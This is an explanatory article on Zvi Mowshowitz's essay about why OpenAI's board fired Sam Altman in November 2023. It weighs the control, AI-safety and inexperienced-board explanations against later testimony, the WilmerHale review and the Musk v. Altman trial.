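# Zvi Mowshowitz's "OpenAI: The Battle of the Board" and the causes of Sam Altman's firing

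## The firing of Sam Altman and the post's explanation

"OpenAI: The Battle of the Board" is an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz about why OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and gave almost no reason. After a staff revolt, the two sides agreed in principle to bring him back, and Mowshowitz published the essay within hours of that deal, on 22 November. His conclusion, the control explanation, is that the firing was a move in a fight over control of OpenAI, and that Altman had started the fight by trying to get one of the directors, Helen Toner, off the board. On his account, Altman and the board had long distrusted each other, and the attempt to remove Toner probably helped prompt the board to act.

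Mowshowitz had no inside view of these events. He worked from press reports and from *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, a list of reasonably certain facts he had published earlier that week. He was not neutral, because he thinks advanced AI could be a catastrophe for humanity, and the directors he defends shared at least some of that worry. That doesn't make him wrong, but it may have influenced him where he infers people's motives from their actions.

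### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. To raise the money, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a company under the nonprofit that could take investment. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, set at 100 times the sum invested for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

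The nonprofit board controlled the company. The company's first legal duty was to advance the aims of the charter, and every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this duty came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could own a share of the company at any one time, and those who did could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Mowshowitz reproduced a warning from the company's operating agreement that investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" (TechRepublic, *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*).

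In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors and can replace them. Nobody outside OpenAI's board had that power over it. Mowshowitz calls such a board answerable to no one, and adds that whoever has a majority of it for one meeting can take it over completely. Both points matter for his argument. The directors could ignore investors if the mission required it, but a shift of one or two seats could also decide who ran OpenAI for good. (OpenAI has since changed the arrangement. Under the structure it announced on 28 October 2025, which OpenAI's *Our structure* describes, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission.)

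Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Mowshowitz found it odd that only half the members were not employees, since American charities of this kind usually need a majority. OpenAI instead judged independence by financial stake, and Altman owned no equity in the company.

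### Five days in November

Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* summarises the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's later reconstruction of the vote. On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors met by video and voted to fire Altman and to remove Brockman from the board. That night they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom they wanted as interim chief executive. They told almost nobody else, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, got one minute's warning.

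The board fired Altman on Friday afternoon in a video call that did not include Brockman. OpenAI's public statement (2023) said that after a "deliberative review process" the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples. Brockman was supposed to give up the chairmanship and keep his job, but he resigned within hours. Altman answered the charge under oath in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against him and OpenAI. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he testified, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, and he spoke of "misunderstandings".

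The board said almost nothing over the weekend. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the cause was a "breakdown in communication" and not malfeasance or anything to do with the company's finances, business, safety or security practices. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) collected press reports that investors were planning lawsuits and hoped Microsoft would withhold computing power, that the directors had agreed in principle to resign but then hesitated, and that Murati and other executives were pushing for Altman's return. On Sunday Altman was back at headquarters, wearing a visitor's badge. The board responded by hiring another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch.

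Early on Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. A few hours later, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He and Murati also signed an employee letter to the board. At first count, 505 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed it, and later counts reached about 650. The signatories accused the directors of incompetence and of never supplying written evidence for their allegations. They said they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised all of them jobs, unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman came back.

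*Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported the settlement before 2 a.m. New York time on Wednesday. Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the six previous directors to keep a seat. Altman did not regain his board seat at this stage. When OpenAI confirmed the arrangement, it gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board and promised an independent review of what had happened. In December the board hired the law firm WilmerHale for the review.

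### The argument

Mowshowitz describes what each party wanted, then recounts the events of October and November. His argument can be arranged in five steps.

1. Altman wanted OpenAI for himself. Mowshowitz writes that "full personal control of OpenAI" had been his intermediate goal from the beginning, because it would bring control over the making of AGI. For now Altman wanted OpenAI to work like an ordinary big technology company in partnership with Microsoft, and over the years he had filled it with people who agreed and who would be loyal to him. By November 2023 he could count on two seats on the board, his own and Brockman's.
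2. The independent directors wanted a more cautious OpenAI. They accepted that it had to sell products to raise money. They did not want it to feed a race between AI companies, or to set off another surge of investment like the one that followed ChatGPT, and they wanted controls in place, including government controls, before AGI arrived.
3. Sutskever held the deciding vote. With three directors on one side and two on the other, neither camp had the four votes that make a majority of six. Sutskever reportedly thought that Altman was moving too fast, but Altman was confident that he would never support a dismissal.
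4. Altman saw an opportunity in the Toner paper, a study that Toner and two colleagues had published in October and that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. He rebuked her for it and then used the quarrel to try to get her off the board. With Toner gone, he would presumably have moved on to the other seats.
5. The directors could now fire Altman, if Sutskever would join them, or they could do nothing and watch him finish taking control. They fired him, with the Thanksgiving holiday about to give them some quiet days for the handover.

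Mowshowitz's explanation depends heavily on the vote count, which he mostly leaves the reader to work out. Without Toner, the board would have had five directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have been a majority. Because the board chose its own members, that majority could have filled the empty seats with allies, after which Sutskever's vote would no longer have mattered much either.

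Mowshowitz also reads the days after the firing as a fight for control of the board. In his view, each side would rather have seen OpenAI wrecked than give the other control. Altman and the staff could threaten to move to Microsoft together, and the directors could reply that an OpenAI wholly under Altman might serve the mission worse than no OpenAI. He thought both threats were serious, so the two sides had to settle on a board that neither controlled. He did not consider this a clear win for Altman, because D'Angelo had already voted to fire him once and nobody knew what Taylor and Summers would find in their investigation.

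### What Mowshowitz knew and what he inferred

The fourth step has the best support. The New York Times had obtained an email in which Altman wrote that he had reprimanded Toner and that her paper was dangerous to the company while federal regulators were investigating it. It also reported, from a person involved in the conversations, that senior leaders including Sutskever had discussed whether to remove her. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing* relayed the newspaper's finding that Altman himself sought her removal in the weeks before he was fired. Mowshowitz's account of the attempt to remove Toner therefore rests on earlier reporting rather than his own deduction.

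There is less evidence for the second step. D'Angelo had said in an interview that January that OpenAI would never become one of the five big technology companies, and Toner's policy work was public. Mowshowitz says only that he presumes McCauley held similar views.

Mowshowitz's first step is an inference about Altman's ambitions, and he had no document to prove it. He relies on Altman's reputation for being good at gaining power, and on an episode at Reddit in which, he alleges, Altman used a manufactured crisis to make other people give up power. He suspects that the quarrel over the Toner paper was manufactured too, but says only that it "potentially" was. He also guesses at what Altman would have done after removing Toner, and says that this is a guess. Altman has described his view of control very differently. Testifying in 2026 about Musk's demand, years earlier, to control a for-profit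 OpenAI, he said the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions.

The weakest part of the explanation is the connection between Altman's attempt to remove Toner and the board's decision to fire him, and the whole explanation depends on it. Mowshowitz acknowledges this near the top, where he warns that "We do not know what motivated the board" and claims only that a recent power move by Altman "likely played a part". He later repeats that nobody outside knew what the directors knew or which combination of factors decided them. The heading over his opening passage, "This is a Fight For Control; Altman Started it", is much blunter, and readers can easily remember it and forget the caveat. Altman could have tried to remove Toner in October, and the board could have fired him in November, for largely unrelated reasons.

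### Conduct in tension with the mission

Since the directors had explained so little, Mowshowitz drew up his own list of things that a board bound by the charter might have held against Altman:

- Altman was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars from Saudi investors for a company that would make chips in the United Arab Emirates and compete with Nvidia, and he was using OpenAI's own fundraising to help.
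- He was looking into a second company, for AI hardware devices. Mowshowitz liked the product idea but saw an obvious conflict of interest, because Altman ran OpenAI and owned none of it.
- He cut prices hard to win customers. That fed the boom in AI and left OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft, which in turn made a threat to decamp to Microsoft more believable.
- OpenAI and Microsoft had, according to an article that Mowshowitz cites, played a central part in lobbying to strip any serious requirements for foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run) out of the European Union's AI Act.
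- He had offered to shield customers from copyright claims, at some risk to the company, and had probably pressed ahead with new products that autumn in spite of safety concerns. The second half of this is an assumption, and Mowshowitz labels it as one.

Mowshowitz also cites the departures that produced Anthropic. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes the New York Times as reporting that in 2021 a senior scientist and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out, failed, and left. Mowshowitz thinks this counts against Altman either way, because if the researchers were right to go, Altman was not keeping to the charter, and if they were wrong, he had still created a rival and sped up the race. The argument is a bit too simple, since people also leave companies for reasons that reflect badly on nobody, but it explains why a director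 might have seen the episode as a warning.

The last item on the list is Altman's treatment of Toner. Mowshowitz calls it "a smoking gun" but grants that the directors had no reason to expect outsiders to see it that way.

The list includes almost no instances of Altman misleading the board, which is what the board's statement accused him of. Customers could see the price cuts and the copyright promise, and the press had covered the chip plan. These are reasons why someone who took the charter seriously might have wanted a different chief executive, and Mowshowitz remarks that a normal CEO had been doing normal CEO things. He could only guess that the directors had many small examples of Altman being less than candid but no single decisive one, and that they kept quiet because people who hear ten examples tend to judge the case by the weakest.

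### The evidence that came later

Almost all the evidence that can test these guesses appeared after the post. Hagey's account, "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI", appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 28 March 2025 as an excerpt from her book about Altman, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12: Battle of the Board Redux*, took it as confirmation of his story. On 1 October 2025 Sutskever testified under oath for Musk's lawsuit. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirms that he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman and thought termination was the appropriate response. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), Farrow and Marantz drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario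 Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

Musk v. Altman went to trial that spring in Oakland, California, where Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" for the firing, as Fortune (2026) reported. Musk complained that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity to private profit. On 18 May 2026, after two hours, the jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The case therefore ended without a ruling on the merits of Musk's complaint or on whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

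## Two rival explanations: AI safety and an inexperienced board

The control explanation had two rivals almost from the start. According to the safety explanation, directors who worried about AI fired Altman to slow OpenAI down. People who hold this view often point to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of that movement prioritizes risks from AI. According to the process explanation, an inexperienced board hastily fired Altman over conduct that did not require dismissal. Both explanations could be partly true, because the first concerns the directors' motives and the second concerns how well they did their job.

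### Directors who worried about AI

About a week after the firing, Elon Musk was asking what had scared Sutskever so much that he wanted Altman gone, and seemed to suspect that Sutskever had seen something frightening at OpenAI (Mollman, 2023). The explanation that lasted was ideological. Mowshowitz, writing in 2025, attributed it largely to Altman's allies, who called the firing a coup by "the safety people" or "the EAs". Hagey's account opens with a similar warning from before the firing, when the investor Peter Thiel told Altman over dinner that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI and that half the company believed their ideas.

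One of OpenAI's lawyers, Sarah Eddy, still raised this subject at Sutskever's deposition in October 2025. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to effective altruism. She then had Sutskever confirm that Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, Dario Amodei's sister. McCauley had served on the British board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. These links alone show only which causes the two directors cared about and whom they might have known.

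Sutskever, who cast the fourth vote, is better evidence for the safety explanation. He was co-leading OpenAI's research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and the New York Times described him as deeply concerned that AI could one day destroy humanity. He complained to the independent directors about lying and mismanagement, but he connected these to safety, writing that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", according to the New Yorker's investigation, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Sutskever expressed the same concern at the trial in May 2026.

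### Toner's remark and the call with Anthropic

Sutskever said in his deposition that, after the firing, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it even more directly than that. Out of context, her reply sounds like a wish to see OpenAI fail. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but his own answer at that point was "definitely" no.

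Mowshowitz thinks people misrepresented the remark. He takes Toner to have been comparing OpenAI's destruction only with an OpenAI wholly under Altman. That is a charitable reading, since Sutskever's account includes no such comparison and Mowshowitz was not in the room. The charter gives her some support, though, because the mission it sets out did not depend on OpenAI surviving. Under the charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to bring about AGI that benefits everyone. Another clause, which Tech Brew describes, would require the company to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to help it instead. Toner made the remark after the vote, so it is better evidence of what she would risk to keep Altman out than of why she had wanted him out.

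The talks with Anthropic raise a similar problem. Sutskever testified that on Saturday 18 November, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic under Anthropic's leaders. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The board then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it", but he remembered the other directors as a lot more supportive, especially Toner.

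If Sutskever is right, the directors were willing, a day or two after firing Altman, to consider handing OpenAI to a company whose founders had left it partly over safety. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the safety explanation. But when the transcript came out, Toner wrote that she had not made the call happen and that Sutskever was wrong to remember other directors as supporting a merger. She does not dispute that the call took place. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* reproduces her statement, and Mowshowitz finds her highly credible.

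The board might also have listened to Anthropic because OpenAI needed a new leader. OpenAI had just lost its chief executive, and Mowshowitz reports that the board turned to Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI before it settled on Shear. Even directors with no strong views on AI risk could have been interested in an offer of ready-made leadership.

### The reasons the participants gave

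Shear was one of the first to respond to the safety explanation. When he took the job, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety and that its reasoning was completely different. It isn't clear how much he knew, since Mowshowitz reports that Shear could not get a full explanation from the board either and threatened to quit if he didn't get one.

The later testimony is stronger evidence. Toner said one starting point was Sutskever coming to her with his own concerns, and she described a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). McCauley listed lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, and spoke of "repeated crisis events" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati testified that Altman would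 say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denied being dishonest and told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

Murati has disputed how large a part she played. In March 2024 the New York Times reported that she had taken her concerns about Altman to board members. She told her staff that the directors had come to her, that Altman already knew everything she told them, and that she had fought the firing "aggressively". Mowshowitz reproduces her message in *OpenAI: The Board Expands* (2024).

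Toner and McCauley have a reason to prefer this version of events, because it is easier to defend in court a claim that Altman misled them than a claim that he was moving too fast. Sutskever and Murati don't have that reason, and both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, but they still testified that he told people contradictory things. WilmerHale's lawyers also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about "the pace of development". If they were right about the pace, the directors did not fire Altman to slow the company down, as the safety explanation usually claims.

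### Can Mowshowitz have it both ways?

Mowshowitz now rejects the safety explanation much more firmly than he did in the post. In 2025 he called it a false narrative. That November, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*, he wrote that the attempt to fire Altman was "mostly not a fight over AI safety" and was about "ordinary business issues". He added that he had said so at the time.

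The post is hard to reconcile with "ordinary business issues". Mowshowitz described a fight over OpenAI's "direction" as well as its board, in which the independent directors favored caution. Several of the possible grounds for dismissal he listed would bother a director worried about AI.

The two positions can both be right if the alleged dishonesty caused the firing and the disagreement over safety was the background. McCauley's testimony shows how this might have happened. She believed that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but only if its leaders kept the board informed. She said the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. A director who expects AGI to arrive and relies on the chief executive to report on its progress will tolerate less evasion than a director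 of an ordinary software company. Some of the alleged untruths were also about safety reviews, so the concerns about safety and honesty overlapped.

Mowshowitz gives safety one role, as a motive for Altman. He suggests that stories like Thiel's made Altman and his allies paranoid about the directors, and that this paranoia led Altman to try to force Toner out. He offers no direct evidence of what Altman was thinking.

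This reconciliation works, but Mowshowitz would have to modify his position slightly. He argues that any responsible board would have removed Altman on the facts in Hagey's article, which would make the directors' views on AI irrelevant. But if those views made the directors less willing to tolerate evasion, the views were part of the cause. The testimony does not support the stronger claim that these directors would have fired a chief executive they trusted for moving equally fast.

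Mowshowitz also changed the emphasis of his own explanation. In 2023 he put the struggle for control first and treated distrust as background. By late 2025 he was calling the affair "primarily a lying and management problem", combined with the attempt to oust Toner.

### An inexperienced board

According to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, the conventional wisdom ten days after the firing was that the board had overreached. WilmerHale later gave this view its most authoritative support, after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings on 8 March 2024.

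WilmerHale attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. It found that the board's public statement had accurately described the decision and the reasons for it, and that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". But they had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. They expected his removal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board, which still included D'Angelo, unanimously backed Altman and gave him back his board seat.

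Taylor told reporters that the affair was "simply a breakdown in trust" and that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Sutskever, who had taken part in the process, was harsher, saying in his deposition that it was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He had not spoken to several of the people named in his memo, and could not recall any discussion with the other directors about doing so.

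Nadella testified that the attempt to remove Altman was "amateur city" and that he never received "a specific answer" about the reason, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. Courthouse News reports that he thought there might have been some "jealousies". Altman criticised how the board handled his removal and called the events an "incredible betrayal". Neither man is a neutral witness, because Musk was suing both Altman and Microsoft, and Nadella had offered Altman a job the weekend of his removal. Sutskever also had an interest, since he estimated his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion, but he gave some of the most damaging testimony about Altman.

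Readers of the post on the forum LessWrong had raised similar objections in 2023. One suggested that the four directors could have called a meeting of all six, announced their plan, and asked Altman and Brockman to respond before any vote. Another asked why the four hadn't filled the empty board seats with sympathetic members. Someone replied that Altman, still in charge of the company, would have treated such appointments as a vote of no confidence and might have retaliated.

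Mowshowitz accepts much of the criticism. He thinks the directors botched the firing, and in 2024 he called their failure to expect a fight "a massive error", because Altman was known to be good at such fights and had no equity to lose if OpenAI collapsed. But he objects that focusing on their incompetence distracts from Altman's conduct. This is partly an argument about what deserves attention, but he also has a point about causes. Inexperience can explain why the board acted so quickly and explained itself so badly, but not why four directors wanted Altman gone. WilmerHale attributed that to lost trust, which is close to Mowshowitz's current explanation.

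### How far to trust the WilmerHale review

In *The Board Expands*, Mowshowitz discussed the review under the heading "The Investigation Probably Was Not Real". He relied on a Washington Post report in which one person WilmerHale had interviewed said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. He also quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had heard that the inquiry was narrowly about the firing. This was thin evidence for such a strong claim. OpenAI said that WilmerHale had the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and that it examined issues it had identified itself as well as those the old board already knew about.

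In 2026, the New Yorker's investigation made the criticism more serious. Reporters had understood in March 2024 that the lawyers submitted a report and OpenAI chose not to publish it. Farrow and Marantz found that the review had produced no written report, as Tech Brew also notes. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they described an inquiry that focused on possible crimes and did not examine much of Altman's earlier conduct. Altman told them he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had been briefed orally on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members thought that doubts about the review might require another investigation.

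A narrow inquiry could easily have missed something, so this criticism weakens the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It affects the findings about haste less, because Sutskever confirmed under oath that the board had rushed.

Sutskever's testimony also suggests a reason other than inexperience why the board gave Altman no hearing. He did not send Altman his memo because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Some LessWrong readers had guessed in 2023 that the directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to talk one of them out of firing him. If so, the directors hurried partly because they thought Altman had power over the board, and some of the evidence for the process explanation also supports the control explanation.

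## Who moved first: the Toner paper, the board seats and Sutskever

The post's claim that "Altman started it" rests on a quarrel over a policy paper that very few people had read. Toner published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels in October 2023. It is about how governments can tell what other governments and companies really intend to do with AI.

### The Toner paper

Anyone can announce good intentions, so "Decoding Intentions" examines costly signals, which are statements or actions that will make the sender lose money, reputation or political standing if it fails to follow through. The summary published by CSET, Toner's research centre at Georgetown, lists four kinds. A government or company can tie its hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building test facilities. It can take on installment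 costs, which fall due later, such as continuing checks on how it uses its chips. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it bears up front but may recover over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

Two of the paper's three case studies are about governments. The third is about companies that release large language models, and it uses OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4 as an example of a signal that partly failed. OpenAI published the card, which described the model's risks, when it launched GPT-4. Researchers liked it, but the paper argues that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. The paper accepts that OpenAI meant ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, built on a model its customers already used. Even so, ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors, and Google set up a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. The paper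 says this looked a lot like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It also mentions complaints about copyright, the working conditions of data annotators, and how easily users could get round the safety controls.

Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable, and so gave up revenue. "Decoding Intentions" counts that lost revenue as an installment cost and says Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

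Mowshowitz called the paper "a trifle" and thought its criticism of OpenAI was true. The criticism is mild, but the paper also states as fact that Anthropic's motive was to promote good industry norms and not to win market share. That is a generous claim, especially since the paper is about how hard it is to know anyone's intentions. A chief executive could reasonably dislike one of his directors giving a competitor that much credit.

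### Altman's complaint

In the email the New York Times obtained, Altman wrote that he and Toner disagreed about "the damage of all this", and that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". He was worried about the Federal Trade Commission's investigation into the data behind OpenAI's technology. Toner defended the paper as academic work. According to the Wall Street Journal, she also told the board she wished she had phrased some of it better, since she had not expected a wider audience.

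Mowshowitz thought Altman was wrong even to rebuke Toner, because a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission has to allow debate and criticism. He did not see how an inquiry into data was relevant to the paper, and he doubted that Altman believed the paper carried much weight.

One LessWrong reader could not imagine any board tolerating a member who criticised the organisation in public when she could make the same points in the boardroom and vote on them. Others replied that plenty of organisations do tolerate it, and one compared directors to legislators, who openly disagree with the majority though nobody expects them to resign. The best reply was that if a researcher may never criticise an organisation, people have little reason to believe her when she praises it. That applies to Toner, who worked in AI policy research.

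Sutskever agreed with Altman about the paper. In his deposition he called it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate", although all he could remember of its contents was that it praised Anthropic. He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should be asked to leave the board, and at least at one point he had supported the idea. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone, so he had little obvious reason to make Altman's grievance look respectable. (He did think that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.)

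If Sutskever found the paper close to improper, Altman could have been sincerely annoyed by it too, which makes it harder to believe that he manufactured the quarrel, as Mowshowitz suspected. Mowshowitz based his suspicion on the Reddit comparison, but his post gives that episode only a sentence and does not explain what the crisis was or who gave up power. One LessWrong reader asked him what had happened at Reddit, having found only that Reddit's Steve Huffman had praised Altman's value to its board. Even a well-documented precedent would show only that Altman was capable of such a manoeuvre, and this one is too vague to be strong evidence.

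Altman could still have been sincerely annoyed and also have seen a chance to get rid of a director he found difficult.

### What Altman allegedly told Sutskever

A chief executive who sits on a board can ask the other directors to replace a colleague. The more serious allegation is that Altman lied to them while doing so.

In December 2023 the New Yorker reported that Altman had approached directors one at a time about replacing Toner. When the directors compared what he had told them, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. A person familiar with Altman's perspective told the magazine that Altman admitted to being "ham-fisted" in his attempt to remove a director, but denied trying to manipulate the board. This account is secondhand, but it suggests Altman did not dispute trying to remove her.

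Time reported the same month that Altman had told one director that another wanted Toner out immediately, which two people familiar with the discussions said was untrue. The New York Times then identified McCauley as the director whose views Altman had allegedly misstated. Toner made the accusation under her own name in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. Hetzner (2024) covered the interview for Fortune in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. In March 2025, Hagey identified Sutskever as the director Altman had spoken to. In her account, Altman told him McCauley had said that Toner should leave over the paper, which McCauley had not said. Mowshowitz thinks this alone would require a board to fire its chief executive.

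Together, these reports may be weaker evidence than they seem. The early articles relied on unnamed people close to the board, quite possibly the same few people each time, and Toner was describing a conversation between two other directors. Sutskever could settle the matter, but when OpenAI's lawyer asked him what he and Altman had said about Toner leaving, he replied that he did not remember the specifics. He neither confirmed nor denied the story in that exchange.

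Altman's answers at the trial were general, like his remark about "misunderstandings". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree. Futurism reports that when Molo raised McCauley's charge that Altman had created a toxic culture of lying, Altman replied that he did not hear her testimony.

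None of these answers addresses the conversation about Toner. Altman could have honestly misread a remark of McCauley's as support for his position, but that is unlikely if Hagey is right that McCauley said nothing of the kind.

### Counting the votes

Inventing an opinion for McCauley would have been useful because the board had so few votes. In the year or so before the firing, three directors left: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman from Texas. Nobody replaced them. Willison notes that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should fill the empty seats.

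Mowshowitz counts all three as Altman's allies. If he is right, and if Altman and Brockman always voted together against the three independent directors, the board would have split as follows, depending on Sutskever's vote (votes for Altman come first).

| Board | Sutskever with Altman | Sutskever against Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Nine members, before the departures | 6–3 | 5–4 |
| Six members, autumn 2023 | 3–3 | 2–4 |
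| Five members, if Toner had left | 3–2 | 2–3 |

Altman had a majority on the board of nine whatever Sutskever did. On the board of six, he could not win a contested vote even with Sutskever's help. Removing Toner would have let him win with that help, but Sutskever could still have joined D'Angelo and McCauley to outvote him.

Altman also needed a way to remove Toner. If removing a director took an ordinary majority of the board, he needed four votes and could hope for only three. Two LessWrong readers found no rule about tied votes in the bylaws, but under ordinary majority rule a tie would leave Toner in her seat. McCauley could have supplied the fourth vote. If Sutskever believed McCauley wanted Toner gone, he would also have believed Altman had enough votes.

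One reader suggested that Toner might have been barred from voting on her own removal, in which case three votes to two would have been enough. Another thought Altman never meant to hold a vote, which would have meant open conflict, and wanted to pressure Toner into resigning quietly. Either way, McCauley's supposed opinion would have helped Altman by making it look as if the idea had support beyond his own side. This gives him a motive for the alleged lie but doesn't prove that he told it.

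The departures also fit poorly with the post's account of Altman. Mowshowitz had described Altman's goal from the beginning as full personal control of OpenAI, and someone with that goal would not usually give away a majority of the board. In 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that letting three allies go without replacing them was "a truly epic level of incompetence", since Altman knew plenty of qualified people who were loyal to him. Perhaps Altman was careless, or perhaps he cared less about the board than Mowshowitz supposed.

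Replacing the three board members may also have been harder than Mowshowitz thinks. If they had left one by one, Altman would have needed Sutskever's vote to choose a successor from the first departure onward, and Sutskever was a less reliable ally than he seemed.

Another objection is that board seats hardly mattered by then. One LessWrong reader argued that Altman already controlled OpenAI in practice, because the staff and a major investor would follow him if the board fired him. Altman said something similar on a 2024 podcast, in a clip that Molo played at the trial. He said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a failure of governance (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). But this was hindsight, and in the autumn of 2023 the directors still expected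 a majority vote to settle who ran the company.

### Sutskever's year of waiting

Mowshowitz portrays Sutskever as loving OpenAI and fearing that AGI might arrive soon. He did not know what had turned Sutskever against Altman. A detailed theory on LessWrong dated the change to 15 November, two days before the firing. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives were discussing that day, in a chat channel that included Sutskever, how to distance the company further from effective altruism. According to the theory, Sutskever realised that Altman had not been candid with him about why he wanted Toner gone.

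Sutskever's testimony rules out that date. He said he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", though he would not call it planning, because it had not been feasible. He confirmed Hagey's statement that he had been waiting for the board's dynamics to allow it. He needed a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he had one after the run of departures. Hagey traces his search for a replacement to a dispute over research, whose direction Altman had promised both Sutskever and his colleague Jakub Pachocki they could set.

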